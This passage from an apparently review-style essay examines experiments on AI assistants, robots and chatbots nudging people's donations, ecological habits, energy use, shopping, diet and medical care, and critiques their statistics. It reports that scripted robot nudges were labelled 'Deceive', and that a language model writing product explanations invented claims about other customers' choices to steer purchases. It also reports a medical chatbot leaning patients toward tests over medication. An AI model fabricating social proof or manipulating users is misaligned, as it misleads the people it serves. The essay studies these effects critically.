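| Conlon and Schwardmann | Made ten varied decisions | Varied by task | A chat before some decisions | None | Opposing choices moved closer together |

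Conversation length is the least convincing explanation. The lottery conversations were the shortest of the donation chats, but Leib and colleagues changed people's conduct with a single paragraph. In the lottery study, conversations with human advisers lasted about a minute longer than those with the AI and had no more effect.

The amount of money may matter more. Giving away 21p of an unexpected £1 is easy, but £97 is enough for people to have thought about what they would do with it. In the first petition experiment, the bonus varied from £0.50 to £4, and the persuasive conversations still raised donations by 12p when it was £2 or £4. That suggests the effect doesn't vanish as soon as the sum grows, but nobody has tested a persuasive assistant with anything close to £97. The lottery complicates the comparison, since promising money has little expected cost for people who probably won't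 win.

The tasks also differed in what people had already committed to. In the lottery study, people who received advice had first stated how much they planned to give, and this amount strongly predicted their final decision, possibly because they wanted to be consistent. In the petition experiments, people said beforehand how much they supported the cause but decided whether to sign only after the chat. Commitment can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants in the 30 decision tasks also stated a leaning first and still moved away from it.

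The assistant's goal is the best-supported explanation for the difference in average donations. An AI told to raise money got people to give about 21 percentage points more of their bonus. One that argued for a petition also raised donations to the petition's cause by about 5 points, as a side effect. One with no goal had no detectable effect on donations. The charities, models and sums all differed, so the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat the £97 lottery with the same model, telling it to encourage giving in one group and only to discuss the decision in another.

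If the goal does matter this much, experiments with persuasive instructions are a poor guide to how everyday assistants affect people's conduct, and a better guide to how a company or campaign could use assistants to change it. They are also better evidence about starting an action than about stopping one. Hackenburg and colleagues' assistants asked people for a signature or a donation, and mostly succeeded with the signature where people already agreed. The user with the angry message to her sister already has a plan of her own, and the closest case in these experiments is the advice to report a die roll honestly, which didn't work. Nearly all the observed acts also took place within minutes of the conversation, whereas saving energy or changing a diet means acting repeatedly after it ends.

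## Spoken nudges about ecological habits: the Paris experiment

The assistants that won signatures and donations argued with people for several minutes, but a French project called "Bad Nudge, Bad Robot" tested only a few sentences spoken just before a question. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who studies emotion in speech, set it up with linguists and with economists at RITM, a university laboratory near Paris. RITM explains that speakers such as Google Home could become a means of influencing people, yet they were "neither regulated nor evaluated". In *Spoken Language Interaction with Virtual Agents and Robots (SLIVAR)* (Devillers, Kawahara and colleagues, 2020), Devillers describes plans to find out whether children and elderly people are easier to nudge, and to start a debate on whether designers should build nudging robots.

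The project's main experiment with adults is the one in which Kalashnikova and colleagues placed linguistic nudges before questions about green habits. They recruited 98 native French speakers at a cultural association in Paris. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They filled in a written survey, rating from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt seven habits, such as buying an electric car.
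2. They went to a room and made small talk with a woman from the research team, a humanoid Pepper robot or a Google Home speaker.
3. They made imaginary choices in which the greener option cost more money or time, such as shopping at a local market instead of a supermarket.
4. They answered the seven questions again, aloud, each after a nudge. Quiz questions in between helped to hide the purpose.
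5. They made a few more imaginary choices, then took a personality test.

The robot and the speaker were Wizard of Oz machines with the same synthetic voice. They and the woman all used the same fixed script. Some participants heard only nudges in favour of the habits, and the rest heard only nudges against them. Within each set, some nudges appealed to reflection and others to emotion.

| | For the habit | Against the habit |
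|---|---|---|
| Reflection (electric cars) | "the maintenance cost is lower by at least 25%" | "Electric cars' production is as polluting as gas cars' production." |
| Emotion (French green beans) | "you are already one of the most responsible citizens" | "Farmers must use many pesticides, which can enter your body" |

### Which ratings changed

Kalashnikova and colleagues tested whether ratings changed after the nudge, first by the nudge's direction and then by who delivered it. The table gives their p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

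| Habit | Nudge for | Nudge against | Human | Robot | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French green beans | 0.14 | 0.000006 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| Plant protein instead of meat | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| Tote bags | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Home-made cleaning products | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Electric car | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Electric scooter | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
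| Train instead of plane | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

They count four habits on which people changed their ratings with the human, and two each with the robot and the speaker. From this they conclude that a human influences people on more questions than a machine does. They also conclude that a nudge can move people against mainstream opinion, because the discouraging nudges changed ratings on three habits.

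The first conclusion is fragile. With seven habits and three partners, there are 21 tests, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0024. Only two results pass, the robot with green beans and the speaker with electric scooters, and none of the human's four do. The correction is strict, and seven of the 21 results fall below 0.05, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them all. But the correction moves the human from first place to last, which is a good reason not to rank the partners by counting significant results.

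A better way to rank the partners would be to test whether ratings changed more with the human than with the robot, but the article reports no such test. The groups also differed in size, and the same change is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger group. The figures for each partner seem to combine people who heard opposite nudges, so their changes could cancel out.

The results by direction hold up better after correction for multiple tests. There are 14 of them, so the corrected threshold is about 0.0036, and all five significant results pass. Kalashnikova and colleagues describe the discouraging nudges as lowering people's willingness, but they report no average ratings, so the size of the effects is unclear. For scooters, even the direction is uncertain. Both nudges changed ratings, but the one against scooters described an accident and the one in favour was a joke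 about an accident, which may not have made anyone keener to ride.

The green-bean result is the strongest in the table, but the article's examples of the written and spoken questions don't match. The written one is about willingness to buy imported beans, and the spoken one is about beans grown in France. If the wording really switched and the researchers didn't reverse the scale, that alone would have made ratings jump. But ratings in the encouraged group should then have jumped too, and they didn't change significantly, so a misprint or a reversed scale seems more likely.

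Kalashnikova and colleagues also note that most of the significant changes followed emotional nudges. By their classification, four of the eight emotional nudges worked, as did one of the six reflective ones. If both kinds were equally likely to work, a split at least this favourable to emotional nudges would occur by chance about one time in four. Each habit also had its own nudges, so the emotional ones may have done better only because people have less settled views about scooters than about meat.

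### What else could have moved the ratings

Part of the article compares 51 "nudged" people with 22 who were "not nudged". Everyone appears to have heard nudges, and the article elsewhere describes the 22 as people who did not change their ratings, so they do not seem to be a control group. Even that description is hard to reconcile with the statement that the researchers selected all 73 because their ratings *had* changed. Listeners heard less confidence in the voices of the "nudged" group early on, and more interest once the nudges began. This may hint at who is easier to influence, but it can't show whether ratings would have changed without any nudge.

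They might have, because people gave their first ratings on paper and their second aloud, on camera, with two members of the research team in the room. Speaking alone may change answers. *The role of voice-enabled smart devices in promoting prosocial shopping behavior* reports four studies in which people shopping through a voice assistant were more likely to make choices such as buying a sustainable brand or donating at the checkout. Park, Han and Sela, in *Splurging with Alexa*, found that shoppers using voicebots chose expensive upgrades more often than those using screens or text, apparently because talking to a voicebot takes effort and leaves less attention for the cost. The effect was weaker when shoppers talked to a human. Switching from paper to speech could therefore have raised ratings for greener and more expensive options, and by different amounts for different partners.

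That wouldn't explain a fall after discouragement, but other parts of the procedure might. Just before the nudges, people had worked through choices that reminded them how much time and money green habits take. Many had also started with high ratings, which have more room to fall than to rise.

Kalashnikova and colleagues suspect that people overstated their willingness on the form to look like good citizens, and that the discouraging nudges then made a less green answer seem acceptable. If so, the nudges changed what people were prepared to admit, but may not have changed their actual willingness to buy an electric car.

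### The first session

Comparing people who heard opposite nudges about the same habit avoids these problems, since both groups went through the same procedure. An earlier session, held in December 2021 at the Collège des Bernardins, allows this comparison. *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022) describes how 49 people rated five habits. The robot, speaker or human asked for both sets of ratings aloud, so there was no switch from paper to speech. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two mixtures of encouraging and discouraging nudges. The table shows the average change in points.

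| Habit | After a nudge for it | After a nudge against it |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made cleaning products | +0.36 | +0.24 |
| Tote bags | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Electric car | +0.52 | −0.03 |
| Train instead of plane | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Less meat | +0.13 | −0.06 |

For two of the five habits, people were slightly less willing after encouragement than after discouragement. The only sizeable gap in the intended direction was 0.55 points, for electric cars. Assuming the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95 percent interval for that gap runs from −0.1 to 1.2, so it too could be due to chance. The researchers call their more detailed results from this session tendencies that need confirming.

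It is unclear from the later article whether its 98 people include these 49. In 2021 the encouraging nudges seemed to have more influence, but in the later analysis the discouraging ones changed ratings on more habits. Kalashnikova and colleagues attribute the later result to high first ratings, which encouragement had little room to raise. Both sessions measured only stated willingness, which is a weaker test than the trials that record what people buy or how much energy they use.

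### Why children may differ from adults

The project had begun with children. Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, had 91 French-speaking pupils aged 5 to 10 talk to a Google Home, a Pepper robot or a human at a private primary school. In their first results, both machines influenced the children more than the human did. The three stages of the project therefore gave three different answers about who has the most influence:

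| Participants | What the researchers compared | Most influential partner |
|---|---|---|
| 91 children | Choices in a game | Robot and speaker |
| 49 adults | Spread of the changes in ratings | Human and machines about equal |
| 98 adults | Number of habits with a significant change | Human |

The children's age may explain the result. Discussing a separate robot study, the roboticist Tony Belpaeme told Euronews (2018) that children readily suspend disbelief and treat a robot as a character, while adults are a little more immune. He added that the robots in that study were small and cute. That description fits Pepper better than a Google Home, which has no face or body but still swayed the children more than a person did.

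The measures also differ, and the 2021 measure is a poor guide to influence. The researchers judged each partner by the standard deviation of the changes in ratings, reasoning that a wide spread means many people changed their minds. But a partner who raised everyone's rating by exactly one point would score zero, and one who moved half the listeners in the wrong direction would score highly. The finding that machines matched the human deserves little weight because it depends on this measure.

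In the later session, adults may have paid less attention to the machines. Judging by the averages for the 73 people whose recordings the researchers analysed, those who talked to the human spoke for about six minutes each, and those who talked to a machine spoke for about three. People sounded more irritated with the speaker than with the human, and their interest in both machines had faded by the time the nudges came. Kalashnikova and colleagues suggest that people felt freer to discuss their disagreements with a human and may trust humans more. They also think the machines disappointed people by being unable to answer questions. A current assistant could answer them, so any real advantage the human had in this experiment might not hold against one.

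### Discouraging people from good habits

In the Paris experiment, some participants heard seven nudges against ecological habits. The researchers took their techniques from a published catalogue of digital nudges, and they list three of the seven, against tote bags, trains and plant protein, under the heading "Deceive". They also class these three as reflective nudges, which are supposed to rest on scientifically proven facts. A nudge can fit both labels. For example, making a tote bag may well use more water than making a plastic one, but someone who hears only that fact can be misinformed about which to use. None of these three nudges changed ratings significantly.

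The encouraging nudges weren't entirely honest either. One told people that their answers placed them among the most responsible citizens, but the script was fixed, so they presumably heard this whatever they had answered.

There is a reasonable case for running the experiment anyway, because finding out whether a machine could talk people out of a good habit requires testing one, and companies that sell through smart speakers might learn the answer first. A university ethics committee approved the procedure, and participants signed a consent notice. They knew that the study concerned ecology and conversations with machines, but not that it was testing how easily they could be swayed. The Collège des Bernardins later helped bring the subject to the public through LISN's conference *Nudge and conversational agents*, and France's digital ethics committee has also taken up nudging by chatbots.

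The researchers also owed participants an explanation afterwards. In December 2021, staff told them the aim of the study and answered their questions. The 2024 article mentions a snack, a personality test and questions about the experiment, but no debriefing as such. Neither article describes anyone going back over the claims one by one. A participant who knew the aim of the study would still not know whether French soil is unsuitable for green beans, as one nudge asserted, or how the pollution from an electric car compares with that from a petrol car once both are on the road. The researchers could easily have given participants a sheet with the missing facts. Researchers could also avoid much of the problem by nudging people about invented products, much as Yazan and colleagues invented a city with a flood barrier, although people may care less about a product they can never buy.

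## Trials on saving energy and buying greener products

The Paris experiment measured only what people said they were willing to do. In Beijing, researchers recorded what people used. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing behavioral nudges with large language model-based iterative personalization*, tracked the electricity and shower hot water of 233 students in university dormitories. After a four-week baseline, every student received a weekly message for five weeks, starting in December 2024. The messages came from a chatbot on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and students could write back at any time. Li and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups:

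- **Text report (77 students):** how much they had used, and how that compared with similar students.
- **Picture report (78):** the same information in a visual format.
- **Personalised advice (78):** the picture report plus suggestions written by a language model.

### How the agent wrote and revised its advice

Each week the agent, which ran mainly on OpenAI's o1 model, received a file on each student. The file held background details, answers to a psychological questionnaire about conservation, usage records, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had sent. The agent then worked through four steps:

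1. It described the student's recent usage, as in the other groups' reports.
2. It updated the student's profile by answering set questions, such as which changes the student was most likely to make and whether earlier suggestions had worked.
3. It gathered possible suggestions, some from a library built from 3,219 documents and some of its own, and chose two for electricity and two for hot water.
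4. It placed each suggestion in the student's daily routine and estimated the saving, with an everyday comparison.

The agent's instructions never changed, but the file grew, so a student who complained about a suggestion one week could get a different one the next.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a student who cuts 30 seconds from each of five weekly showers, at a flow of 30 litres a minute. They put the saving at about 600 litres a month, or 200 cups of coffee. The correct saving is a little over 300 litres, and 200 cups would hold 600 litres only if each cup held three litres. A researcher screened every suggestion before it went out, but only for safety, hygiene and ethical problems. If the real messages contained similar mistakes, some students may have acted on inflated figures.

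The agent prompted students and did not contradict them. It might tell them that they used more than their peers, but it had no instructions to argue against anything they had said they wanted.

### What the students saved

Li and colleagues estimated each group's average use during the five weeks, adjusting for students' earlier use and personal characteristics. The "saving" in the table is how far each group's estimate fell below the baseline average for all students combined.

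| | Text report | Picture report | Personalised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per room per day | 2.58 kWh | 2.53 kWh | 2.03 kWh |
| Saving | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water per person per day | 34.7 litres | 32.1 litres | 31.1 litres |
| Saving | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

Students who received only a text report also used 14.1 percent less energy than before, so the 32.4 percent fall cannot all be attributed to the advice. The trial had no group without messages, so the 14.1 percent fall could reflect the weather or students' knowledge that researchers were watching their meters, as well as the feedback itself. The team's earlier survey experiment, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), included a group without nudges but measured only intentions.

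Rooms in the advice group used 0.56 kWh a day less than those in the text group (p = 0.014), a gap of 18.3 percentage points in the saving rate. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.0 kWh, so the true effect could be trivial or almost twice as large as the estimate.

The hot-water result is weaker. The advice group used 3.6 litres a day less than the text group, but the rough interval runs from 7.7 litres less to 0.5 litres more. The picture group, which received no advice, showed most of the same difference from the text group. The advice group used only one litre a day less than the picture group, which could easily be chance.

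The analysis covers 169 students for electricity and 166 for hot water, so more than a quarter are missing from each. If students who ignored the advice were more likely to be missing, the results would make it look more effective than it was. The electricity figures are also for whole rooms, so a roommate who leaves the heater on can hide a participant's savings.

### Personal advice or any advice?

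All three groups received feedback, a comparison with other students and a weekly message from the same chatbot, so these can't by themselves explain why the advice group used less electricity. The picture format can't either, since it made almost no difference to electricity use on its own.

Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation, because students paid more of it to the personalised messages. About 70 percent of students in the advice group opened a report and replied at least once, compared with 57 and 58 percent in the other groups. Li and colleagues adjusted for engagement and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the main results. But the messages partly caused the engagement, so the adjustment is hard to interpret.

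A larger problem is that the other two groups were told how much energy they had used but, unlike the third, received no advice on using less. A standard list of energy-saving tips might have produced much of the same benefit, so the trial needed a fourth group with such a list to show what personalisation added. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the parts of their package.

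The timing of the gains gives little sign that constantly revising the advice made it more effective. The advice group's lead over the text group in electricity savings rose from 8.4 percentage points after the first round to 18.3 after the second, then stayed between about 18 and 19. If the agent had kept improving its advice to each student, the lead might have kept growing, although the revisions may have kept it from shrinking. The early increase also coincided with a switch from a preview version of o1 to the full release.

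For hot water, the lead was largest after the first round, at 10.7 points, and then settled at around 7. Li and colleagues suggest that a shorter shower is uncomfortable every time, whereas switching off an unused light takes almost no effort. This explanation is plausible, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. Three months later, students in the text and advice groups reported little return to their old habits, though this finding, unlike the earlier results, relied on self-reports.

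### Who responded, and at what cost

Li and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict how much electricity each student would have used with a text report instead. By this estimate, the quarter of the advice group that saved the most already cared more about conservation (3.77 against 3.51 on the questionnaire) and had more money to live on (about 2,500 yuan against 1,800). The advice may therefore have done more to help willing students act than to persuade reluctant ones. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues' assistants gained most of their extra signatures from existing supporters. Li and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and no one can observe what an individual student would have done without the advice.

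They also sorted students by how their electricity use changed over time. In the advice group, 39 percent made large early cuts, compared with 26 percent in the text group. The groups in this analysis were so small that the gap could be due to chance.

The advice cost about $8 per student in model fees, not counting the time a researcher spent reading every suggestion, and saved about $2 in utility bills. Model prices have fallen rapidly since the trial, so the financial balance may now be better. The researchers estimate that the computing used at most 0.3 kWh per student, far less than the roughly 20 kWh saved.

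### A whale, two celebrities and a text box

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *Whale You Go Green?* that a conversation with a talking avatar had a detectable effect on greener shopping, but a similar conversation with a plain text chatbot did not. They recruited 576 people in the United States and assigned them to six groups, five of which had a conversation of at least five minutes about packaging and sustainable products. Four of these groups spoke with an avatar, which was an animated beluga whale, an AI imitation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, an AI imitation of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to the text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

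Before and after the intervention, participants chose between two products in each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price with different amounts of packaging. The researchers use the term "behavioral tendency" for this choice, and for donating and sharing climate information. They did not observe what participants did outside the study.

| Outcome | What the researchers recorded | Result straight afterwards, compared with no conversation |
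|---|---|---|
| Product choice (tendency) | Four choices on a screen, with nothing bought | 0.40 to 0.61 more green choices with each avatar; no difference with text |
| Donation (tendency) | Share of a bonus pledged to a climate cause | No significant difference |
| Sharing information (tendency) | Stated willingness | No significant difference |
| Green consumer values (attitude) | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Significantly higher only with the whale, by 0.36 points |
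| Plans for the next week (classed as an attitude) | Stated intentions | More interest in refillable products with the whale and Thunberg |
| Climate policy (attitude) | Stated support | No significant difference |

People who had no conversation also chose 0.57 more green products the second time, perhaps because they worked out what the task was about. That is more than half of the rise in each avatar group, so without the no-conversation group, the avatars' influence would have looked much larger than it was.

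The text chatbot and the unnamed woman had the same facts and similarly neutral instructions, yet people chose 0.40 more green products after talking to the woman. Information and a few minutes of attention therefore don't explain the whole effect. The difference could come from her face, her voice or people speaking instead of typing. Personalised wording can't explain it, because both assistants had information about the participant.

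The conversations mostly prompted people to think about packaging, though the assistants sometimes answered an objection. For example, the Thunberg avatar acknowledged that refilling can feel like an extra step, then argued that it was a choice to put something else first. The study did not test whether such replies worked better than agreement. Choosing the greener product also cost nothing, even in the imaginary shop.

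About two months later, 287 people returned. Before any further conversation that day, those assigned to the whale chose an average of 0.66 more green products than those assigned to no conversation (95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.10). No other group chose significantly more than the no-conversation group, and no group, including the whale's, had significantly greener attitudes. Direct comparisons found no significant difference between the avatars, so the result doesn't show that the whale was more persuasive than the others.

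The result at two months does not show that the effect of one conversation lasted that long, because the researchers had invited people to a second session with the same assistant in between. A software fault also left usable records for only 142 participants. The later result comes from the same kind of on-screen task, so people may have remembered a rule for answering it without applying the rule in a shop.

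Simulating shoppers with a language model is a poor substitute for following real ones, though it would be an inexpensive way to test more avatars. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *From Synthetic to Human*, found that simulations of participants overestimated how much chatbots change environmental behaviour.

### The same label in different words

Many shopping assistants have only a sentence or two to explain a recommendation. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from four recommendations. Two had a green attribute, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. All four equally matched the person's stated preferences, such as a dark roast or a swimming pool.

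Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations in four styles. The table shows how often people chose one of the two greener options.

| Explanation of the greener options | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|
| Fit with the person's preferences only | 51% |
| Plain mention of the green attribute | 54% |
| Emphasis on the attribute's benefits | 69% |
| Claim that other customers chose it for this attribute | 67% |

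Both persuasive versions led to significantly more green choices than the plain mention. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone does not change choices, but this is slightly too strong, because the rough interval for its effect runs from 9 points fewer green choices to 15 points more. People rated the explanations as more useful when they included the plain mention, so a favourable rating was again a poor guide to choice.

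Every explanation was personalised, including those that mentioned only preferences, so the differences can't be due to personalisation. All three versions that mentioned sustainability also showed a visual badge on the greener options. Differences among those three can't be due to the badge, but the persuasive wording might have had less effect without it, since text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot.

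A more serious problem is that the model had no evidence for its claims about other customers. The researchers told it to describe what similar customers "actually did", but the prompt they published supplied only the user's preferences and the product's attributes. The model still wrote of one coffee that customers had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging".

The experiment doesn't compare different wordings of the same facts, although Halimeh and colleagues say it does. One version added an apparently invented fact, and it led to more green choices than the plain truth did. The version that emphasised benefits also went beyond the label, in one case by linking a hotel's certificate to preserving the planet for future generations. The researchers' fact check found that 99.2 percent of the explanations were supported, but it checked only the environmental attribute.

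All four options already suited the person, so these explanations didn't contradict a stated preference. They gave people a reason to choose between nearly equal options, and people who saw the persuasive versions found the choice easier. The choices were hypothetical, and people saw no prices. Someone who had asked for the cheapest hotel might respond quite differently if an assistant recommended a greener, more expensive one.

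### Feeling guided by a chatbot

For *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, Rüger, Janssen and colleagues asked 110 students in June 2025 to imagine buying a hoodie for €59.99, with greener delivery costing extra. Each student saw a screenshot of a chatbot at the checkout. For some, the chatbot had preselected sustainable shipping (a *default* nudge). For others, it reported that 76 percent of customers had chosen sustainable shipping (a *social-proof* nudge). The chatbot didn't contradict a preference in either case, because the students hadn't stated one.

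| Average rating on a six-point scale | Default | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of choosing standard shipping | 4.48 | 3.66 |
| Feeling that the chatbot had guided the decision | 3.06 | 3.89 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Rüger and colleagues recommend social proof for this purpose, but they had no control group without a nudge, so it is unclear whether social proof made students keener on sustainable shipping or the preselected option put them off. The comparison is also unfair to the default, which works largely because people leave a preselected option alone. The students saw only a screenshot and had to give a rating, so they could not simply leave the option selected.

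The researchers treat the second row as a measure of "perceived manipulation", and their statistical model suggests that social proof worked partly through this feeling. It would be odd if feeling manipulated made people more cooperative. A simpler reading is that students who found the 76 percent figure persuasive then accurately reported that the chatbot had guided them. The analysis can't establish which came first, because students gave both ratings after seeing the screenshot.

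A customer can be guided without being manipulated, as when a good shop assistant helps them decide. The question may mainly have measured whether students noticed an attempt to influence them. A sentence about other customers is easy to notice, but a preselected box can steer people who don't recognize it as influence.

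## Trials on diet, exercise and medical care

A preselected delivery option has to work only once, whereas a diet depends on decisions that people make several times a day. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, tested for seven weeks whether a language model could help people keep to their own dietary goals. They randomly assigned participants to three versions of a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and 81 people completed the trial:

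- **Basic (26 people):** messages from fixed templates, with no language model.
- **Reworded (27):** the same messages, rephrased by a language model to sound more varied.
- **Counselling (28):** reworded messages, plus a second model that offered support with problems such as eating under stress.

All three versions of the chatbot read the person's food diary in MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, and followed the same daily routine. At 10 a.m. the chatbot checked the previous day's entries and queried anything implausible, such as a diary with fewer than four items. At 4 p.m. it reminded anyone whose diary was still empty, and at 6 p.m. it prompted people who hadn't written to it for 36 hours. People could also ask for a summary of what they had eaten or a comparison between two periods. The third version also offered counselling on Fridays.

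The researchers measured how far each person's intake was from the goals in the app. The table shows how many percentage points closer each group came, on average, between the first and last weeks. A minus sign means the group moved further away.

| Goal | Basic | Reworded | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Carbohydrates | 2.5 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| Protein | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
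| Fat | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Sodium | 1.1 | −9.1 | 7.5 |
| Sugar | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |

The counselling group improved most on three goals and the basic group on the other three. Only one of the 18 comparisons between groups was statistically significant (the counselling group against the reworded group on carbohydrates), which is about what chance would produce. Weekly ratings of positive and negative feelings didn't differ significantly between groups either. In every group, people sent fewer than half as many messages in the last week as in the first.

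The trial gives no good evidence that adding these language models improved the chatbot, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot and its daily reminders improved anyone's diet.

### Why good laboratory scores did not carry over

Both models had done well in earlier tests. When 20 people compared the templates with the reworded messages, they preferred the reworded version about 65 percent of the time and found it more natural 72 percent of the time. The counselling model came closest to experts' answers on two of three automatic measures of similarity. But neither test measured whether anyone ate differently, and the reworded messages were still only reminders to fill in a diary.

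In use, the chatbot had problems that those tests couldn't detect. About half the people with a language-model version said it had trouble understanding them, for example when they made typing errors. Many wanted meal suggestions, which the researchers had ruled out for safety. The counselling model couldn't see the food diary, so it gave general advice even though people had spent weeks recording exactly what they ate. It was also small, and because of an oversight it used only a fraction of the available training examples until the fifth week.

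The counselling model was not designed to object, either. It restated the person's problem, offered comfort, pointed out something positive about the problem and asked permission to make a suggestion. One participant criticised the model's statement that "snacking can be a way to fuel your body" because it could encourage the habit the person wanted to break. The researchers didn't test a franker version, which might have helped more or driven people away.

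### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about symptoms, gave general information and reminded patients that it didn't replace a doctor.

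The researchers call the chatbot's advice "directional" because it consistently leaned one way. The chatbot mentioned medication in 59 percent of its replies and diagnostic tests in 58 percent, although patients seldom raised either subject. It attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5 percent of the time.

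Hospital records from 11,666 visits show that care changed in the same direction. About 87 percent of visits ended with a prescription and 23 percent included a test. The table gives the chatbot's effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
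| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks (borderline significance) | −1.2 | −7 |

Total spending didn't change significantly. The same doctors didn't change how they treated patients who had no link to the chatbot, so the effect seems to have come through the patients who used it.

### Offering a chatbot and using it

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link, or 17.1 percent. The first column of figures shows the *intention-to-treat effect*, which compares all visits with a link to all visits without one, whether or not the patient used the chatbot. This keeps the comparison random, which would not be true of comparing users with non-users, because users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

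To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, the researchers assumed that a link had no effect on patients who ignored it. The whole difference must then come from the 17.1 percent who used it:

effect of using = effect of offering ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 points

Every 1,000 offers lead to 171 uses and 46 fewer visits with a prescription, or about 27 fewer such visits per 100 uses. This estimate applies only to patients who use a chatbot when offered one. Those who ignored the link might have responded differently.

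A fall of 27 points is surprisingly large, given that the average conversation was little more than one message and one reply. The estimate assumes that the invitation didn't affect patients who ignored the link, but some of them may have reacted to it, perhaps by preparing questions or asking a different AI. If so, 27 is too high. The 4.6-point figure doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to offer such a tool to similar patients.

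### Contradicting a doctor

This assistant gave patients reasons to question a doctor they hadn't yet seen, whereas most of the assistants described so far contradicted their own users, if anyone. Of the users who answered a survey, 81 percent said they had told the doctor about the chatbot. Prescriptions fell and tests rose mainly among doctors who said they valued what patients had learned elsewhere, and the effects were much smaller among doctors who wanted patients to follow instructions strictly. The assistant's influence therefore seems to have depended on the doctor's willingness to listen.

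After the visit, 84.5 percent of surveyed patients with a link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90 percent of those without one. They were also slightly less likely to be very satisfied (83 versus 86 percent), though that gap could be due to chance. Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with a link, so these differences may partly reflect who replied. Hospital records show no detectable change in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors ordered. The fall in "observed" compliance that Chen and colleagues mention refers to doctors' impressions, not to the records.

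The researchers attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer might be blamed if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, whereas patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. When the researchers gave patients' opening messages to six widely used models, the models showed the same pattern, recommending tests without a warning in 92 to 99 percent of mentions but medication in only 10 to 56 percent.

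This is good evidence that the caution is common, but weaker evidence of the reason for it, because a careful doctor who hadn't examined the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. The experiment also didn't compare the chatbot with a less cautious one, so some of the fall in prescriptions could have come from patients being better prepared. Still, the use of both drugs and tests changed in the direction the chatbot advised, so the advice is the most likely explanation.

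It also shows how an assistant can change average behaviour without being told to persuade. In the £97 lottery, ChatGPT mostly agreed with each person's plan, and the average donation barely changed. The medical chatbot gave nearly everyone the same kind of caution, so its effects on different patients could add up instead of cancelling out.

It is unclear whether patients were better off. Overprescribing of antibiotics in China is well documented, but nobody checked whether patients had needed the prescriptions that were not written. Three to six months later, the effect on prescriptions had disappeared. Patients who had received a link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a later visit, though this difference was of borderline significance.

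### Exercise with and without a language model

Exercise trials can count steps with a wearable device instead of relying on people's memories. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 54 people for four weeks. Everyone had an app with weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they exercised. Half also had a language-model coach that could discuss setbacks and rearrange the plan.

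Participants walked on average 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36 to 72 percent. But the increase was 692 steps a day smaller with the coach than without it. A rough 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more, so a large advantage for the coach is unlikely, at least over four weeks. Every group had the app, so the researchers can't show how much of the overall increase was due to the app and how much to joining a paid exercise study.

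People with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group, though the researchers didn't test this difference for significance. The researchers suggest that such beliefs may lead to more exercise later, but a four-week study can't establish this.

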